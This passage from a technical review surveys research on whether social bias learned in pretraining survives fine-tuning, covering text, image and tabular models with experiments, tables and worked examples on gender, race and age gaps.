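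To check whether later training had changed the underlying mechanism, the researchers added noise to the words that name the group, which disrupts the preference. They then restored one internal activation at a time to see how much of the preference returned. In the finished model, activations copied from the pretrained model restored the preference about as well as the finished model's own. Preferences for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2, but in every model those about gender remained the strongest, followed by profession and race. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reaches a similar result for stories about workers whose gender the prompt leaves open. Later training made the models choose women more often in all occupations, but the occupational stereotypes persisted.

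These findings come from stereotype tests on general-purpose models, not from decisions such as hiring. Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested the link more directly by removing stereotypes from three models and then adapting them to decisions about people, with the records written out as text. To remove the stereotypes, they trained the models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as possible answers. The loss lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, raises that of the other one, penalises any difference between the two, and keeps the model close to the original on neutral prompts. Without the difference penalty, the two smaller models overshot and chose the anti-stereotypical answer almost every time.

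They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA. The table shows values before and after the removal of stereotypes, with smaller gaps being better.

| Model | Stereotype gap | Equalized odds gap, UCI Adult | Equalized odds gap, ACS Employment | Equalized odds gap, German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
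| Phi-3 | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

The stereotype gaps fell by 85% to 93%. On the two larger datasets, the gaps in actual decisions fell by 4% to 11%. With the models frozen and only a logistic regression trained on their vectors, the decision gaps on those two datasets fell by 1% to 9%. Results on German Credit, a small dataset, varied widely in both directions. Arzaghi and colleagues found the overall improvement statistically significant, with no significant loss of accuracy.

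Removing the stereotype from the backbone therefore helped only slightly. Part of the reason may be that the records included each person's sex, so the classifier could learn from the labels how sex relates to income even if the model no longer associated poverty with women. Correcting the task data was no more reliable. When Arzaghi and colleagues added copies of the UCI Adult records with the sex changed, Phi-3's gap fell further than with stereotype removal (to 0.305), but Llama's barely fell (to 0.298) and Gemma's did not fall.

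### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how each team adapted the model. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of biographies can overwrite an association or create a new one. Prompting leaves the weights that produced the stereotypes unchanged, and the prompts that Sivakumar and colleagues tested held at most 100 solved examples to counter the stereotypes. LoRA falls between full fine-tuning and prompting, as do frozen backbones and fine-tuning on small datasets, which image researchers have studied as separate causes of bias transfer.

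The measures differ as well. Steed and colleagues compared pronoun probabilities in templates with error rates on biographies, while Sivakumar and colleagues used one measure and one set of sentences for both sides. Noise in either measure weakens a correlation. Under the usual assumption that the errors are independent, the observed correlation is

r_observed = r_true · √(R_u · R_d),

where R_u and R_d are the reliabilities of the upstream and downstream measures, meaning the correlation each would have with a repetition of itself. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a researcher would observe only about 0.51. A weak correlation can therefore reflect a poor test of stereotypes. Conversely, using the same sentences on both sides can inflate a correlation, because any quirk of a sentence affects both measurements.

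There is good reason to doubt the upstream tests. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) applied three debiasing methods to BERT-large and ALBERT-large and scored the results with two popular tests. One measures how close the vectors of stereotyped words are to those of gendered words, and the other is the pronoun test that Steed and colleagues used. The tests gave conflicting results on BERT-large. Context-debias scored much better on the vector test but worse on the pronoun test, while SentDebias did the reverse. Yahia and colleagues found a similar problem with two newer benchmarks. Removing Reddit posts from the pretraining data reduced gender stereotypes on both, but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

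Tokpo and colleagues also object to measuring SentDebias with the pronoun test, as Steed and colleagues did. SentDebias adjusts a model's final vectors but not its inner layers. In the pronoun test, it neutralises the pronouns instead of the occupations, so the score is low whatever the inner layers associate with each job. If so, the upstream bias in that experiment may have fallen only in the measured score, which would help explain why the downstream bias did not change. However, SentDebias also scored best on a version of the test that predicts the occupation from the pronoun, which weakens the objection. The objection also does not affect the experiment without pretraining, where there were no stereotypes to hide.

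Finally, weakening a stereotype is different from removing information about S. Tokpo and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the vectors of female and male words such as "she" and "man", then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". In ALBERT-large, the probe matched these words to the stereotyped gender almost as accurately after SentDebias as before. Its predictions were much less confident, but a classifier can still use any consistent difference between the groups, however small, because training can give it a larger weight.

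None of the three methods alone consistently reduced the classifiers' true positive rate gap on biographies or on a dataset of toxic comments. Deleting a long list of gendered words and names from the task data reduced it, and so did adding copies of the texts with the genders swapped. Swapping genders in both the pretraining data and the task data produced the lowest gaps. SentDebias did help on another measure, the average change in a prediction when the gendered words in a text are swapped. This may be because, in a classifier, it acts on the vector for the whole text.

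The failures of these methods are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a backbone's representation Z were independent of S. A model with no stereotypes about surgeons can still encode that a biography describes a woman, and it can then learn from the fine-tuning labels that women are less often surgeons.

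## Whether bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning in image models

Studies of text models mostly examine the biases a backbone already has. With images, researchers can add a known bias to the pretraining data, such as a yellow square on some of the dog images, and then vary one condition at a time. These experiments show how a bias can survive fine-tuning and when it disappears.

### Directions missing from the fine-tuning data

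Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the mechanism with a linear classifier, p = σ(w · x). Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights w. For an example x with label y, the gradient of the loss is

(σ(w · x) − y) x,

which is the example itself multiplied by a number. Each training step therefore adds a multiple of some fine-tuning example to w. The total change lies in the *span* of the fine-tuning data, meaning the set of all weighted sums of the examples. If the examples have no component in some direction, w keeps its pretrained value in that direction.

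Suppose a model with two weights predicts whether the person in a photograph is old. Let x₁ be 1 if the face has wrinkles and −1 if not, and let x₂ be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The pretraining photographs showed many old men and young women, so the pretrained weights are (1, 2). A developer then fine-tunes the model on women only. Since x₂ is always 0, the gradient for w₂ is always 0 and w₂ stays at 2. If 90% of the wrinkled women and 10% of the others are labeled "old", w₁ converges to about 2.2, where σ(w₁) = 0.9.

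| Predicted probability of "old" | Pretrained, w = (1, 2) | Fine-tuned on women, w = (2.2, 2) | Fine-tuned on women and men, w = (2.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with wrinkles | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Woman without wrinkles | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Man with wrinkles | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Man without wrinkles | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The model fine-tuned on women fits its training data well, but it gives a man without wrinkles a 45% chance of being old, compared with 10% for a similar woman. In the last column, the developer also trains on men whose labels depend on wrinkles in the same way. The gradient then changes w₂ as well, and with enough training the bias disappears.

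Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a general version. With a suitable learning rate, fine-tuning converges to

ŵ = w* + P w₀,

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, w₀ is the pretrained weight vector, and P w₀ is the part of w₀ perpendicular to all the fine-tuning examples. In the example fine-tuned on women, this is (2.2, 0) + (0, 2). The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum. It would not have one if wrinkles predicted the label perfectly, because w₁ would then grow forever. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero during training, would also slowly shrink w₂.

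Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves the pretrained weights unchanged in many directions. If the input has 768 dimensions and the developer has 500 examples, the examples span at most 500 directions, so the weights stay the same in at least 268.

A deep network is not linear, and a developer who freezes the backbone usually trains a new last layer, which starts without pretrained weights. The bias then survives in the representation Z. Suppose the frozen layers in the example output a single number, z = x₁ + 2x₂. A man without wrinkles and a woman with wrinkles both have z = 1, so no last layer can distinguish them, even one trained on perfectly balanced data. A real Z has hundreds of numbers, so a new last layer can usually cancel some of the bias, but only if the frozen layers represent the task's features separately from gender.

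### A yellow square in ImageNet

Salman and colleagues tested these ideas by pretraining a ResNet-18 on ImageNet after adding a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs. They left the labels unchanged, so the square became evidence for "dog". They then fine-tuned the network on a range of other datasets, such as photographs of food, aircraft and cars, with no squares in the training images. Their measure was the share of correctly classified test images that the model gets wrong once the square is added:

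P(C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y),

where C is the classifier and T adds the square. A square can confuse any classifier, so they compared the results with those of a backbone pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

With the backbone frozen and only a new last layer trained, the square caused more errors with the altered backbone on every target dataset. It still did so with full fine-tuning, but less often. Putting squares on a small percentage of the pretraining images was enough to produce this effect. Adding more of them made the pretrained model more sensitive to the square but had no consistent effect on the fine-tuned one. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the other architectures tested were less affected by the square than ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning. The main results may therefore overstate how much of a planted bias survives when all layers are trained.

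Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding the square to fine-tuning images at random across all classes, so that it was unrelated to the class. This eliminated the bias when they trained all layers but only reduced it when they froze the backbone, as expected from the example with a single number z.

Ordinary photographs gave similar results. One backbone was trained to distinguish cats from dogs on pictures in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. After fine-tuning on 485 photographs of each animal, none with people in them, the model still favoured "dog" when a person was in the picture, whether or not the backbone was frozen.

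They also found biases that nobody had planted. An ordinary ImageNet backbone associates a chain-like pattern with the class "chainlink fence". After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no fences, adding the pattern to test images pushed the predictions towards one class. A network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch was unaffected. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a large fine-tuning dataset does not remove a bias if it lacks the relevant feature.

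### Gender and age in photographs of faces

Salman and colleagues pretrained networks to distinguish old from young faces in CelebA. The biased training set had 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, and the control set had 2,500 of each. They then fine-tuned both kinds of network on three versions of a set of 10,000 new photographs, half of old faces and half of young ones. One version had only women, one had 80% women, and one had equal numbers of women and men.

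In all three versions, the model built on the biased backbone depended more on gender than the one built on the control backbone, whether the backbone was frozen or fully fine-tuned. The women-only result matches the two-weight example. The bias that persisted in the equal version is more troubling, because those data contain no link between gender and age, and full fine-tuning could change every layer.

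### Eleven attributes and a backbone trained on gender

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained one backbone to classify the gender of people in CelebA and three control backbones to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each on 11 other attributes, updating every layer and using 1,024 images per attribute. They measured bias as the difference between women's and men's false positive rates.

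The gender backbone produced no more bias than the most biased control for seven of the eleven attributes. The exceptions were earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky looked for what distinguished the two sets of attributes. They considered the attribute's correlation with gender in the fine-tuning data, measured as women's share of the people who have the attribute, and its *salience* relative to gender. To measure salience, they trained a network on images where gender and the attribute always occur together, then tested it on all combinations to see which it had learned better. Their regression used each attribute twice, once at its natural correlation and once at 80%. The backbone's bias mattered more when the correlation was stronger (effect size 2.19, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute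 (1.30, 0.27 to 2.34). The intervals are wide because there were only 22 observations, but both exclude zero. Presumably a network that already recognises gender will learn little about a subtle feature like bags under the eyes if gender predicts the label well.

The amount of fine-tuning data also mattered. For earrings, the gender backbone and the control were about equally biased once fine-tuned on around 512 images or more. For bags under the eyes, which are less salient and more strongly correlated with gender, this took around 4,096 images. A network trained from scratch on small samples was fairer than both but much less accurate, and its accuracy caught up only when it was trained on the full dataset of about 130,000 images.

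More fine-tuning data did not always shrink the difference between the two backbones. Wang and Russakovsky selected photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, in which the objects strongly predicted a person's gender. The difference grew when they increased the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 10,000 images. They suspect that the network kept using the correlation because it was so useful.

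### Small changes to the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky asked whether a developer could keep an accurate but biased backbone and correct the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned MoCo, a backbone pretrained on ImageNet without labels, on 1,024 CelebA images in which women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. They raised this share either by collecting different images or by giving more weight to some of the existing ones, and left the test set at 20%. The table shows how much higher the false positive rate was for men.

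| Women's share of people with the attribute | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighting | Gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% nearly halved the gap without reducing accuracy. Reweighting helped less but needs no new photographs. With only 128 images, the balance had to change more to get a similar effect. For chairs in COCO, the most accurate backbone had a gap of 0.024, and raising women's share from 20% to 40% reduced it to 0.002 while AUC stayed at 0.84.

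The same approach worked when the pretraining data had too few relevant examples. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned two backbones to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a set of photographs from homes around the world. With 128 fine-tuning images, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, a backbone pretrained on geographically diverse images was 13.1% accurate and an ImageNet backbone 8.4%. With 20% from Dollar Street, the ImageNet backbone reached 21.7%, so replacing about 13 COCO images with Dollar Street images improved accuracy more than changing the backbone did.

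Cohen-Wang and colleagues picked 32 photographs of women from CelebA and used image editing to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, blond or not blond. Fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, on these 64 images gave much better results for the worst-served group than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, where blond men are rare. The set contained no men, so the model's treatment of men must have come largely from pretraining. Salman and colleagues' women-only data had the opposite effect, because their backbone had learned to associate men with old age. When a fine-tuning set leaves out a group, the model's treatment of that group depends more on the backbone, which helps if the backbone already treats that group well.

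### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between their conclusion and Salman and colleagues' to frozen layers. They always trained the whole network, whereas Salman and colleagues froze layers when they got their most pessimistic result, that debiased data cannot fully remove a bias. The experiment with random yellow squares supports this explanation.

Parts of a "frozen" network can still change during fine-tuning. Many image networks use *batch normalisation*, which rescales a layer's outputs using running averages of their mean and variance. Salman and colleagues froze the weights but let these averages update. Ramapuram, Busbridge and Webb (2021) tested the effect of updating them in *Evaluating the fairness of fine-tuning strategies in self-supervised learning*. They pretrained a network on CelebA without labels, adapted it to predict 40 attributes,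 and split the people by each of the other attributes to find which group got worse predictions. That group's typical F1 score was 0.43 with everything frozen, 0.69 when only the averages updated, and 0.72 with full fine-tuning. Much of the gain reflects better predictions for everyone. The average F1 score for bald people, who make up 2% of the dataset, differed from other people's by 0.19 with everything frozen, 0.17 with updated averages and 0.10 with full fine-tuning.

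Freezing cannot be the whole explanation, since Salman and colleagues' face model remained biased after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced photographs, more than the 4,096 that sufficed in Wang and Russakovsky's hardest case. Salman and colleagues' backbone had learned to use gender as a clue to age, and fine-tuning continued with the same task, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's had learned to recognise gender but not to connect it with earrings or bags under the eyes. A shortcut that already solves the new task fairly well produces small errors, and therefore small gradients to correct it. Wang and Russakovsky also searched for the best learning rate and weight decay, while Salman and colleagues used one setting for the face experiments, which may have removed less of the original bias.

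The number of fine-tuning images, and how strongly the relevant feature correlates with the label in them, matter only if the images include that feature. Wang and Russakovsky's data always contained both men and women, so fine-tuning could correct the network's use of gender, and more images corrected it further unless gender predicted the label too well. CIFAR-10 contains no chain-link fences, and fine-tuning on its 50,000 images left the bias about fences in place. A developer who suspects a biased backbone should therefore first check that every group appears in the fine-tuning data with every label, and then reduce the correlation between group and label. If the backbone has to stay frozen, even good data may leave some bias.

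### CLIP and the tasks built on it

Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP as their vision component. CLIP learns from web images and their captions, and its biases largely follow those data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in a popular pretraining dataset. A linear fit on how often particular caption words occur with images of men and women predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

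These biases appear directly in the output of an unadapted model. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth et al., 2025) measured whether a face's vector was closer to positive or negative words, then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching sentences for that face and averaged how positive they were. Across 114 analyses of three models and six groups defined by race and gender, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.83. A high correlation is unsurprising because both measures come from the same unadapted model, as in the prompting experiments on language models.

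In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias in CLIP models carries over to systems that use them to answer questions and write captions. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each to the same language model. They froze both models and trained only a small network between them, first on captions for 558,000 images and then on questions and answers. They then compared the bias of each CLIP model with that of the finished system, for various attributes and measures. The strongest of the 28 correlations was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06, and none was statistically significant. Steed and colleagues found a similar result for RoBERTa, but the CLIP models here were frozen, which made transfer more likely in Salman and colleagues' experiments.

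Ramos and colleagues attribute the similarity between the systems to the frozen language model, because the connecting network has to translate every CLIP model's vectors into the form that the language model accepts. To check this, they computed the similarity between every pair of images for each model, then correlated these similarities between models. The average correlation rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after.

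The convergence is real but is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original models already agreed at 0.940 and still differed in bias. The remaining differences could matter too. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the test would miss a true correlation of 0.6 more than half the time. The upstream measurements were also unstable. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias across a whole image collection was the most biased on the pictures with guitars. The results show that choosing the least biased CLIP model by such a score is unlikely to make the final system much fairer, but they leave open whether a strong bias in CLIP, of the kind that Salman and colleagues planted, would disappear.

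*BiasFlow* (2026) tests reuse more directly. It trains a backbone to recognise blond hair in CelebA while reducing the backbone's dependence on gender, then freezes the backbone and trains a new last layer to detect smiles on ordinary, biased data. This produced some gains on the new task but no general benefit.

### Recent evidence from medical images

Developers of medical models often fine-tune a general pretrained model on scans from their own hospital, where shortcuts in the data can match shortcuts in the model. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a network pretrained on ImageNet. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one of its *attention heads*, components that give different parts of an image different weight, concentrated on the corner where hospitals stamp text. After full fine-tuning on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of those 123, and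 the total rose by two images, too few to indicate a real increase.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't suppress the stamps because they identify hospitals with different rates of disease and so help predict the label. This fits Wang and Russakovsky's finding on correlation, but confirming the explanation would require fine-tuning on images whose stamps don't help predict the label. It is also unclear whether the stamps affect diagnoses. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched the head off in an existing X-ray classifier, 4.9% of predictions changed for images with the pattern and 5.2% for the others. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the classifier may make little use of it.

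The best choice of fine-tuning data also depends on how much there is. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned several backbones to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays, using only patients under 60, only older patients, or a mixture. They kept 5,000 healthy examples and varied the number of diseased ones. With a backbone specialised in chest X-rays and 100 diseased examples, training on either age group alone gave better overall results than the mixture. With 500, neither had a significant advantage. As the number of examples grew, younger patients' data became relatively better for the specialised backbone, while older patients' data became relatively better for DINOv3, a general backbone. On photographs of the retina, older patients' data became relatively better for both DINOv3 and a specialised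 backbone.

The confidence intervals account for the choice of test patients but not for variation between training runs, so some of these shifts may be noise. The main comparisons are also of accuracy across all patients, not the gap between age groups. Still, a mixture that works for one backbone and dataset size may not work for another, and developers who correct bias through the fine-tuning data need to test the result on each group.

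## What pretraining does to the fairness of predictions on tables

Text and image backbones usually learn from data about people, as do the classifiers built on them. Pretraining data for tables varies more. A language model that receives a table row as text has already learned from a vast amount of writing about men, women and money. TabPFN has learned only from artificial tables with no people in them. Some medical researchers pretrain on unlabelled records of the same people who appear in the later task's data. Bias can enter at a different point in each case, so "transferred bias" means something different in each.

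### Language models that receive rows as text

Liu, Gautam and colleagues ran an early test in *Investigating the Fairness of Large Language Models for Predictions on Tabular Data* (2023). They wrote each row as a list of names and values, such as "sex: Female" and "education: Some-college", and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for a prediction. For comparison, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a small neural network on the same tables. The tables were UCI Adult; German Credit, where the task is to separate good credit risks from bad ones; and COMPAS, where the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years.

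The table shows their results for UCI Adult, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Women given a high-income prediction | Men given a high-income prediction | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 6.5% | 46.4% | 35.7% | 84.0% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples in the prompt | 8.2% | 33.9% | 42.9% | 70.0% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples with reversed labels | 39.6% | 54.5% | 80.0% | 76.3% |
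| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 7.9% | 26.9% | 47.6% | 61.3% |
| Random forest | 7.5% | 26.9% | 45.7% | 65.2% |
| Small neural network | 8.1% | 25.0% | 49.0% | 61.4% |

The first row is the best evidence that pretraining matters. In UCI Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income, so GPT-3.5 exaggerated a real difference by predicting high income too often for men and too rarely for women. It was given no labelled rows, so the exaggeration must come from its earlier training, or from how that training led it to interpret columns such as occupation and marital status.

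The gap shrank as the model received more task data. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had a true positive rate gap of 13.7 points, against 19.5 for the random forest and 12.3 for the neural network, and its gap varied by about 10 points between runs. On COMPAS, the fine-tuned model had the smallest gap of the three. These figures don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-3.5 remained less fair than the conventional models even after fine-tuning.

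Reversing the labels of the examples nearly eliminated the gap. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence of inherent bias, but it is weak evidence because reversed labels contradict everything the model associates with income, including education and hours worked. Accuracy fell from 78% to 61% for men and from 90% to 68% for women. On COMPAS it fell below 50% for both racial groups, and random guessing would not favour either group.

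Among COMPAS defendants who did not reoffend, GPT-3.5 without examples correctly classified 56.0% of Black defendants and 89.3% of the others. But the rows included the risk rating from the commercial COMPAS system, which is notorious for bias against Black defendants, so GPT-3.5 may have taken some of the bias from that column. On German Credit, it called about 98% of applicants good risks, so its gaps were close to zero, but its accuracy was about 50%.

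Small models may also show almost no gap because they cannot do the task. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), base models given no examples did no better than chance on UCI Adult and had almost no racial gap. Adding examples made them more accurate and introduced a gap in every model, whereas examples narrowed the gap for GPT-3.5, which already linked the columns to income. The size of the gap in the base models depended more on how the researchers chose the examples than on the model.

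### Narrowing the gaps with prompts

The choice of examples in the prompt can also reduce a gap. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, found that including people from the minority group made predictions fairer without reducing accuracy.

Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, compared several remedies for developers who have almost no labelled data. In one, a language model writes a fairness instruction, receives the resulting selection rates for men and women, and revises the instruction 100 times. Another tunes a *soft prompt*, 50 vectors placed before the input, with a penalty on the gap between those rates. A third gives the model examples of similar people of the same sex and varies the share labelled as high earners.

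The table shows the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one on UCI Adult, where 1 means demographic parity. Accuracy is in brackets.

| Model | No remedy | Optimised instruction | Chosen examples | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.78 (77%) | 0.94 (77%) | 0.94 (76%) | 0.94 (73%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 (83%) | 0.55 (81%) | 0.93 (80%) | 0.90 (75%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.51 (79%) | 0.95 (78%) | 0.91 (76%) | not reported |

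Choosing the examples works much like setting a separate cut-off for each group. If most of the similar women in the prompt are high earners, the model predicts a high income for more women. As with separate cut-offs, the developer must therefore know each person's sex when making the decision. The labels in these examples are the model's own earlier predictions, so the method needs hardly any real labels.

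The figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers picked prompts partly by their parity ratio on the test rows. For one model, Llama 3 8B, demographic parity improved but equalized odds got worse, with its ratio falling from 0.90 to between 0.77 and 0.84 under all three remedies.

Cherepanova and colleagues asked larger models to correct their own predictions. The model predicted incomes for 40 people at a time, compared the selection rates of men and women, and changed some borderline predictions if the rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the parity ratio on UCI Adult rose from 0.50 to 0.98, but accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. On a public health insurance task, the ratio got slightly worse.

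### Comparisons with ordinary tabular methods

A developer with plenty of labelled rows has little reason to use these remedies. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight prompting methods, mainly on GPT-4o-mini, with eight conventional bias-reduction methods on four ordinary classifiers. It used UCI Adult, COMPAS and a credit card dataset. The conventional methods scored 48% to 60% better on fairness, depending on the measure, and had 11% higher accuracy. Stronger language models did not reverse the result.

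Li and colleagues also explain that earlier papers looked more promising because they often tested on artificially balanced data, with equal proportions of each group and label. Balancing the test data improved the fairness scores of the language-model methods by 36% to 138%. For demographic parity, part of this improvement is arithmetic, because a group's selection rate depends on its base rate as well as on the classifier. Making the base rates equal removes the part of the gap that comes from them, even though the classifier hasn't changed. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the full training set, it did much better than with prompting, but it was never significantly fairer than the conventional methods and predicted better in only 37.5% of comparisons.

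Language models do have an advantage when part of the record is text. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) used records of 471 homeless people whom outreach workers had visited regularly to predict which of four levels of housing each person would reach. For each level, they measured how far each group's true positive rate was from the overall rate, then averaged the differences.

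| Model | Accuracy | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, no training on the task | 23.2% | 0.012 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 0.071 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned, with summaries of case notes | 68.6% | 0.021 |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 0.071 |

Fine-tuning made the model useful but increased its deviation to the random forest's level. Adding summaries of the outreach workers' notes reduced the deviation. This improvement is plausible, since the notes may describe individual circumstances that the columns omit, but the test set had only about 71 people. Men outnumbered women by roughly four to one, so there were about 14 women across four housing levels, and a single changed prediction could shift a rate considerably.

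For a language model, transferred bias is an association between words and outcomes that affects predictions before the model has processed any labelled rows. It can be measured directly by changing "sex: Female" to "sex: Male" in otherwise identical rows and counting how many predictions change. These experiments mostly compared groups instead, so their results combine the effect of the word "Female" with the effects of real differences in the other columns. They also predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may rely less on such associations or respond better to instructions.

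### How a model pretrained on artificial tables predicts

TabPFN has no such associations. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, describe what it learns instead. Each artificial table comes from its own random *structural causal model*, the set of equations that links its variables. Call this mechanism φ. The network has to predict some of the table's labels from the other rows. Its loss for a new row x with true label y and example table D is

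−log q(y | x, D),

where q is the probability the network gives to the correct label. For a fixed x and D, the average loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus a term that measures how far q is from it. The second term is zero only if q equals

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ.

This formula averages the predictions of all possible mechanisms. A mechanism counts for more if it fits the example rows well and if the program generates it often. Pretraining pushes TabPFN towards this average, and TabPFN approximates it using attention weights on labelled rows.

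A toy version shows where a gap between men and women can come from. Suppose there are only two mechanisms, equally likely in advance. In one, men and women with the same qualifications have the same chance of a high income. In the other, each sex has its own chance. Every value of these chances is equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives these predictions for a new man and a new woman with the same qualifications:

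| Example rows | Weight on "each sex has its own chance" | Prediction for a man | Prediction for a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 men and 5 of 10 women earn a lot | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women earn a lot | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 70 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women earn a lot | more than 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Pretraining does not bias the model towards predicting higher earnings for either sex, so any difference between the sexes in its predictions comes from the examples. Pretraining does determine how many examples the model needs before it predicts a difference close to the observed one. With 10 rows for each sex, the model shrinks the observed gap of 0.40 to 0.23. A cut-off of 0.5 would still select every such man and no such woman.

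The same caution can harm a small group. If the table has hundreds of men and only three women, the model will mostly apply the men's pattern to the women, even where it doesn't fit. So for TabPFN, transferred bias can only mean a general learning tendency, such as a preference for simple explanations, that suits one group better than another.

### Changing the example rows

Since the gap comes from the example rows, changing them might reduce it. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Kenfack and colleagues tested three ways of doing so with TabPFNv2, TabICL (also pretrained on artificial tables) and TabDPT (pretrained on real ones). Five of their eight datasets were census tasks from Alabama, including ACS Income. The others were German Credit, a diabetes survey, and a table of the 40 attributes that people had assigned to the CelebA photographs.

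One remedy was to give the model equal numbers of examples from each group. Another, *correlation removal*, adjusts every feature so that it no longer correlates with S:

z* = z − w(s − s̄),

where z is the original value, s the person's sensitive attribute coded as 0 or 1, s̄ its average, and w the slope of a linear regression of the feature on S. The last remedy keeps only those example rows whose S is hard to guess from the other columns.

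The table shows results for TabPFN on ACS Income, with sex as S. Gaps are in percentage points. The last column shows TabPFN's accuracy when the researchers had it predict sex from the dataset's other columns.

| Example rows | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | True positive rate gap | Accuracy in predicting sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.8% | 14.2 | 5.5 | 77.2% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 81.0% | 14.1 | 5.4 | 77.1% |
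| Correlation removal | 81.4% | 26.8 | 27.4 | 100% |
| Sex uncertain to a logistic regression | 80.9% | 13.1 | 3.9 | 74.7% |
| Sex uncertain to TabPFN | 80.1% | 8.9 | 3.3 | 51.3% |

Balancing the number of people in each group did almost nothing to make predictions fairer, because it leaves the share of high earners in each group unchanged, and the model learns from that share. The toy example illustrates this, since it had equal numbers of men and women from the start.

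Correlation removal backfired because the adjustment itself can reveal the sensitive attribute. Suppose half the people are men, and men work 5.4 hours a week more than women on average. The method subtracts 2.7 hours from every man and adds 2.7 to every woman. If people reported whole hours, a man who worked 40 now has 37.3 and a woman who worked 40 has 42.7. All the men's values end in .3 and all the women's in .7. The linear correlation between sex and hours is now zero, but a flexible model can identify everyone's sex from the decimals. On all eight datasets, TabPFN recovered the sensitive attribute with 100% accuracy after the adjustment.

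However, recovering S did not always widen the gap. On the CelebA table, correlation removal narrowed the demographic parity gap from 14.5 to 13.2 points, although TabPFN could identify everyone's sex there too. This is another case where encoding an attribute does not necessarily mean using it to make predictions.

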